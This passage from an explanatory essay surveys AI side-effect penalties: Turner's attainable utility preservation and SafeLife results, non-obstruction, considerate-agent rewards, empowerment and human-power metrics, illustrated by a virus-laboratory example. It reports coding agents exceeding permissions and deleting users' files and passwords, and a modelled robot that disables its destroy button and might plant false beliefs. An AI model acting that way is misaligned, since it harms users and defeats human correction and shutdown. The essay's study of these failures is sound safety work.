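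Krakovna answered that if she cares only about the green patterns, it is "cold comfort" that the agent that destroyed them wasn't seeking power. If nobody can make new ones, she has lost the ability to get what she wants, which is a catastrophe by Turner's definition. Turner accepted that penalties based on the agent's own goal are "wildly inappropriate" for problems like SafeLife, though he remained slightly more optimistic about them for superintelligent systems. He said it was a great question where to draw the boundary between the two kinds of environment.

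This reply does not help with the virus laboratory, which falls on the wrong side of any such boundary. The laboratory is in the real world, where there are many other agents, and the pandemic kills them.

### Why an unrelated goal protects the green patterns

The version of AUP with auxiliary goals does much better in SafeLife. Suppose an agent stands next to a green pattern that it can rearrange in nine ways or erase permanently. Its primary goal gives the same reward for all ten outcomes, so erasing the pattern doesn't change the agent's attainable utility for that goal.

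Now suppose the agent has an auxiliary goal that assigns each outcome an independent random reward between 0 and 1. While the pattern exists, the agent can choose the best of the ten outcomes, for an average reward of 10/11. After erasing it, the agent is left with one outcome, whose average reward is 1/2. Erasing the pattern therefore reduces the agent's ability to achieve nine out of ten random goals, the exceptions being those that give the empty square the highest reward. These goals are unrelated to what the pattern's owner wants, but using them still protects the pattern because erasing it removes options, and under most goals at least one of those options is better than the one that remains.

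The penalty has to count losses for this to work. A penalty on gains alone, even gains in average attainable utility, would still let the agent erase the pattern.

In 2020, Turner and colleagues tested the version with auxiliary goals in SafeLife, a game that uses the rules of Conway's Game of Life. Each cell on a grid lives or dies depending on how many of its neighbors are alive. The agent can move, and can create or destroy cells next to it. No cells appear or die in the eight squares around it, so it can disrupt a moving pattern by walking past. Depending on the task, it earns reward for building gray patterns in marked areas or for removing red cells.

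The side-effect score measured how far the green cells at the end of a level were from where they would have been if the agent had done nothing. The agent never saw this score. Disturbing one green pattern typically added about 4 to it.

SafeLife levels have billions of possible states, too many for the completely random goals of the 2019 experiments. Instead, the agent moved at random for its first 100,000 steps while a neural network learned to compress what the agent saw into a single number. That number became the reward for the one auxiliary goal. The agent spent the next million steps learning to estimate how well it could achieve this goal. For the remaining 3.9 million steps, it trained on its task with the penalty from equation 1, without the denominator, while $\lambda$ rose from 0.001 to 0.1. The main comparison was with an agent that used the same learning algorithm without a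 penalty.

| Task | Side effects, relative to no penalty | Reward, relative to no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Build gray patterns | 28% | Higher |
| Build gray patterns among more green ones | 63% | Lower |
| Build gray patterns while yellow cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

Turner and colleagues also tried a simpler penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state. In two of the three tasks without random events, the agent with this penalty caused fewer side effects than the AUP agent but earned less reward. When yellow cells appeared at random, it wandered around and usually earned nothing.

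These results are good for a penalty that contains no information about green patterns, but the researchers tested the agents on the same levels they had trained on, eight at a time. In a further experiment, every attempt at the easiest task took place in a new level, and the side-effect score was about 4 with the penalty and 5 without it. Raising the final $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 0.5 cut the reward from 30.9 to 12.1, and at $\lambda = 5$ the agent stopped moving.

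The explanation in terms of lost options is also incomplete. It predicts that more auxiliary goals should protect at least as well as one, as they did in the 2019 experiments. In SafeLife, an agent with four auxiliary goals caused more side effects than an agent with one and earned less than a third of the reward, and an agent with eight earned almost nothing. This surprised Turner and colleagues, who suspected that one goal is enough because a change that ruins one goal usually ruins many others.

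Krakovna worried that readers would take these results as support for equation 5, since both appeared in the same sequence of posts. Turner replied that he had clearly distinguished the two versions. The results don't support equation 5, because it lacks both the auxiliary goal and the penalty on losses that protect the green patterns.

It is also unclear whether auxiliary goals would prevent the pandemic. Turner and colleagues note that an agent may have distant effects that don't show up in its auxiliary values. If the auxiliary goals depend only on what the system sees inside the laboratory, they are as easy to achieve during a pandemic as before it. Goals that depend on the outside world would help if the system can affect that world and correctly predicts what the virus will do there. The method also restrains only what an agent has learned by the end of training. The agent can still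 make serious mistakes while it learns, and a single escaped virus might be enough to start a pandemic.

### Side effects of current AI agents

Researchers have recently measured harms of this kind in AI agents that work with people's files. In an example from *VeriHarm-Bench*, a user asks for a script that appends one file to another and renumbers the lines, without appending the same text twice if it is run again. The agent meets this last requirement by emptying the second file. This doesn't improve the agent's ability to do its task in the future, so a penalty on gains in that ability wouldn't apply. Measuring the agent's ability to achieve an auxiliary goal that depended on the second file would have revealed the loss.

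The four agents in this benchmark completed 95.1% of the 150 tasks correctly on average. But in 58.2% of all cases they completed the task and also caused the harm being tested for, and they completed it safely in only 37.0%. These figures don't measure how often agents cause harm in ordinary use, because the tasks are the best 150 of 1,046 cases found by searching for small changes to the instructions that made weaker models cause damage.

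The rate is lower for the office tasks in *Task Success Is Not Enough*. Among runs that achieved the user's goal, 12.8% also included a change the user hadn't authorized, or 4.1% excluding ambiguous requests. The test measured whether the agent had permission, not how much damage it did, so an unwanted comment on a support ticket counts as a violation.

Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, ran about 7,500 tests on 500 harmless requests. In one, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder that contains two junk files, two project files and an old-looking file with the only copy of some passwords. Three of the four products tested deleted the passwords. In paired tests, Claude Code never went beyond its permission when the prompt stated what the user had authorized, but did so 17.1% of the time when the prompt left this out.

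The same study gives some support to the idea that human control prevents side effects. The language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 1.1% of runs in a product that asks before it continues, and in up to 27.7% in products that let it continue without asking. The products differ in other ways, so we can't attribute the whole gap to asking. Asking first also works differently from Turner's approval incentive, because the user can refuse before anything happens and the agent doesn't need to anticipate being switched off later.

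Turner's version depends on people noticing the harm, and user reports suggest that they often don't. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 207 reported incidents and exploits involving agents and file systems. Agents deleted something in 39% of them, and 42% involved harm outside the project the agent was working on. The paper concludes that neither users nor agents can reliably recognize what an agent's commands do to files.

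*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) found data loss in 31.1% of the failures that users of coding agents reported. In one of them, an agent deleted 3,421 lines of working code over an eight-hour session and added 555 lines that didn't work. The agent gained no power over anyone, and the user could presumably have stopped it at any time. These are only the failures that somebody thought worth reporting, so we can't tell from them how common such damage is.

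## Could the penalty track the power of the people affected?

Equation 5 gives the escaped virus no penalty because it measures only what the virus-designing system can achieve. The direct solution is to measure what the people who catch the virus can achieve and penalize the system for reducing it. One way to write this is

$$\lambda \sum_h \sum_g w_g\,\max\big(V_{h,g}(\varnothing) - V_{h,g}(a),\,0\big),$$

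where $V_{h,g}(a)$ is how well person $h$ could achieve goal $g$ after the system takes action $a$, and $w_g$ is the weight of that goal.

To calculate this, the system has to identify the people affected, including strangers in the town outside the laboratory. It has to model what each person can do and how a fever would change that. It also needs their goals, or a wide enough range of possible goals to average over. For equation 5, it needs only its own reward function and a model of its own options.

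### With the AI on or off

Later in 2020, Turner suggested judging an AI system by what people could achieve if they switched it on, compared with what they could achieve if they left it off. Write $\text{pol}(P)$ for the plan a person would follow if her goal were $P$. The system is *non-obstructive* for a set of goals if, for every goal $P$ in the set,

$$V_P^{\text{pol}(P)}(\text{on}) \geq V_P^{\text{pol}(P)}(\text{off}).$$

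In Turner's example, a person without the AI can choose donuts or dogs. If she switches it on, the AI chooses pancakes, donuts or dogs for her. Pancakes leave her better off if she likes them best, but worse off if she prefers donuts or dogs. Any choice is worse for some goal, because her preferences no longer affect the result. To pass the test for a wide range of goals, a system generally has to leave people some control.

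A pandemic makes people worse at achieving almost any goal, so a system that is sure to cause one fails the test. But the test compares expected values. Suppose people can achieve 50 on every goal without the virus laboratory and 60 with the vaccines it makes possible, and there is a 1% chance of a pandemic that reduces every score to 0. With the system on, they can expect $0.99 \times 60 = 59.4$, more than the 50 without it, so the system passes. The result also depends on what would happen without the system. Turner noted that if another AI is about to kill everyone, a system that kills them first counts as non-obstructive.

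One commenter objected that the test could forbid useful advice. Suppose you aren't sure which of two goals you have, and your current plan is ideal for the first but poor for the second. The AI knows a plan that is 99% as good for the first and much better for the second. If it tells you, you will switch plans and become slightly less able to achieve the first goal, which breaks the rule. Turner's definition allows a small tolerance, which would permit the advice in this case but not in one where switching plans set back the first goal more.

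Turner offered non-obstruction as a way of thinking about what designers want, and said it would be far too hard to compute for use in choosing an AI's policy. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) formally analyzed non-obstruction and a property they call *shutdown instructability*, and proved that shutdown instructability implies appropriate shutdown, human autonomy and the avoidance of harm to the user. The people who die in the pandemic aren't users of the virus system, so a guarantee about users wouldn't necessarily protect them.

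### Adding other people's rewards

Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, propose an objective that an agent can actually learn to maximize. The agent receives its own reward $r_1$ plus a share of what it expects others to receive. When everyone acts at the same time, the formula is

$$r_{\text{sim}} = \alpha_1 r_1 + \sum_i \alpha_i \sum_j P(r_{ij})\, r_j^{(i)}.$$

Here $r_j^{(i)}$ is one of agent $i$'s possible reward functions, and $P(r_{ij})$ is the probability that it is the real one. The "caring coefficient" $\alpha_i$ sets how much agent $i$ counts.

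The experiment uses a grid world inspired by the video game Minecraft. Two agents each have to make a box in a factory, and there is only one key. Each step gives a reward of −1. The first agent learns with $\alpha_1 = 1$, while the second follows a fixed routine and can't finish if the key is gone.

| Weight on the second agent | What the first agent does | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward |
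|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 |
| 0.011 to 1 | Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 |
| Above 1 | Lets the second agent go first | −33 | −25 |

The first agent loses 1 by returning the key and spares the second agent a loss of 90, so returning it is worthwhile once the weight exceeds 1/90. By going second, the first agent loses 8 and spares the other agent a loss of 8, so this requires a weight above 1. A very small weight is therefore enough to prevent most of the harm.

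The same formula penalizes the pandemic. Suppose everyone outside the laboratory receives a combined reward of $W$ per step until a virus escapes and nothing afterwards, and each virus has a 1% chance of escaping if the cabinet is open. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and no textbook, sealing the cabinet every time reduces the system's own total from 10 to 4.74. Leaving it open reduces the people's expected total from $10W$ to $9.17W$. If their weight is $\alpha$, the system seals the cabinet when

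$$0.826\,\alpha W > 5.26,$$

which means when $\alpha W$ exceeds about 6.4. Designers can therefore prevent the escape by raising a weight, which they couldn't do with equation 5.

In most of their paper, however, Alamdari and colleagues assume that the others act only after the first agent has finished. The agent receives its share of the others' expected future returns when it reaches a final state, which gives it a reason never to finish if those returns are negative. Alamdari and colleagues prove that the best policy finishes if there is no discounting, every step gives the agent a negative reward, and some policy is sure to finish. The virus system earns a reward for each virus, so the proof doesn't cover it, and it could design viruses forever without receiving the penalty.

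Another of their formulas counts only harm. It replaces the final state's value to others, $V(s')$, with $\min(V(s'), V(s_0))$, where $s_0$ is the initial state, so the agent gains nothing by making others better off than they were. In one example, several agents take turns playing with a doll. An agent that maximizes the others' average return leaves the doll closer to most of them, but one using the harm-only formula leaves it where it was, because moving it would make one of them walk farther.

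Alamdari and colleagues suggest observation, simulation and crowdsourcing as ways to obtain a realistic set of other people's reward functions, but they did not try to obtain one. They also point out that different people's rewards may differ widely in scale, and that someone could set the caring coefficients to harm people on purpose.

### Measuring control instead of goals

A system can avoid estimating people's rewards by measuring how much control they have. Amodei and colleagues had considered penalizing an agent's own empowerment. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, instead reward an agent for increasing a *human's* empowerment:

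$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p}\, I(\vec{A}_T; S_T \mid s), \qquad R = R_{\text{original}} + c_{\text{emp}}\,\mathcal{E}_{\text{human}}.$$

The mutual information $I$ measures how much knowing the human's next $T$ actions, $\vec{A}_T$, reduces uncertainty about the resulting state $S_T$. The maximum is over all ways of choosing those actions. If nothing happens at random, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states the human can bring about, so someone who can bring about eight states has 3 bits of empowerment.

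In a grid world, a simulated person was surrounded by heavy blocks that the agent could move. The empowering agent helped the person reach the goal in all 100 trials. An agent that tried to infer the goal also succeeded every time when it had two candidates, one of which was correct. When every square was a candidate, it succeeded in only 50% of trials, because it sometimes put a block on the real goal. The empowering agent averaged 4.8 steps, compared with 2.6 for the inferring agent with two candidates.

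Du and colleagues also asked 20 people to land a simulated spacecraft with a copilot that shared the controls. Calculating empowerment took too long, so they instead used the spread of the lander's final positions over ten random simulated flights. The success rate rose from 17% to 33% when the copilot's reward included this measure. But when they gave the measure too much weight, the copilot overrode the pilot and hovered. A hovering lander keeps more options open than one on the ground, but the pilot's goal was to land.

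More recently, *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applied the idea to a coding assistant. It trained the assistant to write only text that a language model can easily predict, so that the programmer makes the important design decisions. The assistant doesn't have to infer what the programmer is trying to build.

Empowerment also counts control that nobody wants. Suppose an assistant can either give you a panel that produces 1,024 patterns of light or unlock four doors to places you might want to go. The panel gives you 10 bits of empowerment and the doors give you 2, so an assistant that maximizes your empowerment installs the panel and leaves the doors locked. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) prove in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* that this failure has no upper limit. Such an assistant can choose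 to give a person unlimited control of irrelevant details instead of letting her achieve every goal she might have.

Their alternative brings possible goals back in. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, developed such a measure, and Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derived a revised version from axioms. Each goal is a set of states that a person might want to reach. Let $C_h^g(s)$ be the discounted probability that person $h$ would reach goal $g$ from state $s$ if she tried, given a model of how she behaves. Her power is

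$$I_h(s) = \log_2 \sum_g C_h^g(s)^{\zeta}.$$

They suggest $\zeta = 2$, which favors reliability. If she can choose between two certain outcomes, she has $\log_2 2 = 1$ bit. If she can try for any of four outcomes but succeeds only half the time, she has $\log_2(4 \times 1/4) = 0$ bits. The light panel adds nothing unless somebody might care about its patterns.

In the 2025 experiment, a locked door separated a simulated person from her goal. The robot didn't know her goal and treated every open cell as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way. This is a proof of concept with one person and one door. The 2026 paper leaves further experiments to a companion paper.

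Both kinds of measure register the pandemic if the model includes the people it kills. Someone who could reliably achieve any of 1,024 goals has 10 bits of power and loses roughly all of it when she dies. Heitzig and Potham mainly study a robot whose only task is increasing people's power, but they also mention using long-term power as a constraint. The virus system could then design viruses only if people's power didn't fall below its initial level. They warn that such a constraint may be impossible to satisfy. The virus system couldn't satisfy it if even a sealed cabinet sometimes leaked and the system did nothing else to increase people's power.

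### Whose power counts?

A system that protects its user's power can ignore everyone else's. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, placed a user, a bystander and an assistant in 400 random five-by-five grids. They measured how much the bystander's actions influenced what happened three steps later, and added this up over time to get $J_B$. The assistant $\pi_A$ disempowers the bystander if

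$$D_B = J_B(\pi_A^{\text{ref}}) - J_B(\pi_A) > 0,$$

where $\pi_A^{\text{ref}}$ is an assistant that acts at random. The table gives the share of grids in which this happened.

| What the assistant can do | Trained to empower the user | Trained to infer the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
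| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Under this definition any drop counts, however small, so an assistant that affected the bystander by chance would score about 50%. Most of these rates are therefore weak evidence of a systematic problem. The 96% rate is stronger evidence, and Yang and colleagues suspect that the assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise and froze the bystander to remove that noise.

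The worst grids are more informative than the rates. In one, the assistant stayed on the bystander's goal. In another, it left the bystander trapped in a corner because the user never needed to go there. Similarly, an assistant that measured only the laboratory director's power could ignore a pandemic as long as the director was vaccinated and didn't need anyone who died.

The obvious remedy is to count the bystander's empowerment too. When the assistant gave both people's empowerment equal weight, the bystander's rose in 52% of the 106 grids where the original assistant had reduced it, with no significant effect in the rest. But the user earned significantly less reward.

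Any such weighting lets the system trade one person's interests against another's. In an example from Alamdari and colleagues, one agent has a garden on the shortest path to an exit and loses 20 whenever somebody walks through it. If the acting agent gives the gardener a weight of 1, it walks around the garden. If it gives her a weight of 10, it also gives up 50 to build a fence, which forces a third agent to take the longer path.

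Heitzig and Potham limit these trades by combining people's power as

$$P(s) = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h(s)},$$

in which a larger $\xi$ gives more protection to the least powerful. With $\xi = 1$, taking away a person's last choice between two options can't be justified by any gain to *one* other person who also has two. But it can be justified by gains to two others. Suppose three people each have two options, so the sum is 1.5. If the robot leaves one of them with a single option and gives the others five each, the sum falls to $1 + 1/5 + 1/5 = 1.4$ and $P$ rises. Their result implies that protecting one person against gains to $k$ others requires $\xi \geq \log_2(k+1)$, or about 33 for the population of the Earth. With a value that high, $P$ depends almost entirely on whoever has the least power.

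The system also has to keep people in the sum after they die. If two people have 1 bit of power each, $P = 0$ with $\xi = 1$. When one dies, $P$ falls to −0.58 if she stays in the sum with 0 bits, but rises to 1 if the system removes her. Under the second approach, a pandemic would look like an improvement. The formal model avoids this by using a fixed list of people. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that larger applications are likely to raise questions about population ethics and who counts as human.

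### Managing people's options

A machine that maximizes people's power has reasons to interfere with them. It has to decide, for example, how many options to offer. In a simple model where a person makes mistakes and $\beta_h$ measures how reliably she picks what she wants, Heitzig and Potham find that the best number is

$$k \approx \frac{e^{\beta_h} - 1}{\zeta - 1}.$$

With $\beta_h = 2$ and $\zeta = 2$, this is about six options, from which she gets the one she wants 60% of the time. With two options she would get it 88% of the time. The robot accepts the extra mistakes because she can reach more goals. It may also ask her to confirm an order. If she makes a mistake 10% of the time and discounts by 0.99 per step, asking once is best.

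These forms of management are mild, but others are more worrying. Heitzig and Potham expect that the robot might give people false beliefs about one another if this helped them coordinate. They also show that in their model the robot usually lets people pause it but disables the button that would destroy it. Its help is part of what makes people powerful, so destroying it would permanently reduce their power. Turner's expectation that people could switch off a badly behaved agent therefore fails for a robot that overestimates its usefulness.

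Penalizing losses instead of rewarding gains removes some of this pressure. Suppose a person has 2 bits of power without the robot and 5 with it. A robot that maximizes her power loses 3 bits of what it values if she destroys it. If the penalty applies only when she has less power than she would have had without the robot, destroying the robot incurs no penalty, and neither does landing the spacecraft. But people can come to depend on a machine. If she has forgotten how to manage alone and would now have only 1 bit without the robot, destroying it leaves her below the original 2, so the robot again has a reason to stop her. Heitzig and Potham suggest reducing dependence by making the robot assume a small chance that it will malfunction.

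A penalty on losses also depends on an accurate model of people. If the virus system estimates the chance of escape at 0.1% when it is really 1%, it seals the cabinet only when $\alpha W$ exceeds 59 instead of 6.4. Designers can allow for errors of this size by choosing a much larger weight, but no weight helps if the model leaves out the town, because the expected loss is then zero. A planner that searches for plans with low penalties will tend to find those whose harms its model misses. Heitzig and Potham warn about "wishful thinking" from convenient but inaccurate models, particularly models of human behavior.

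Equation 5 avoids this problem because its penalty doesn't refer to people. That is an advantage if the only danger is a machine that seeks power, but a decisive disadvantage in the virus example. A rough model of people could be enough to prevent a pandemic when precautions take little effort and the harm is enormous, just as a weight of 1/90 was enough to make the first agent return the key.
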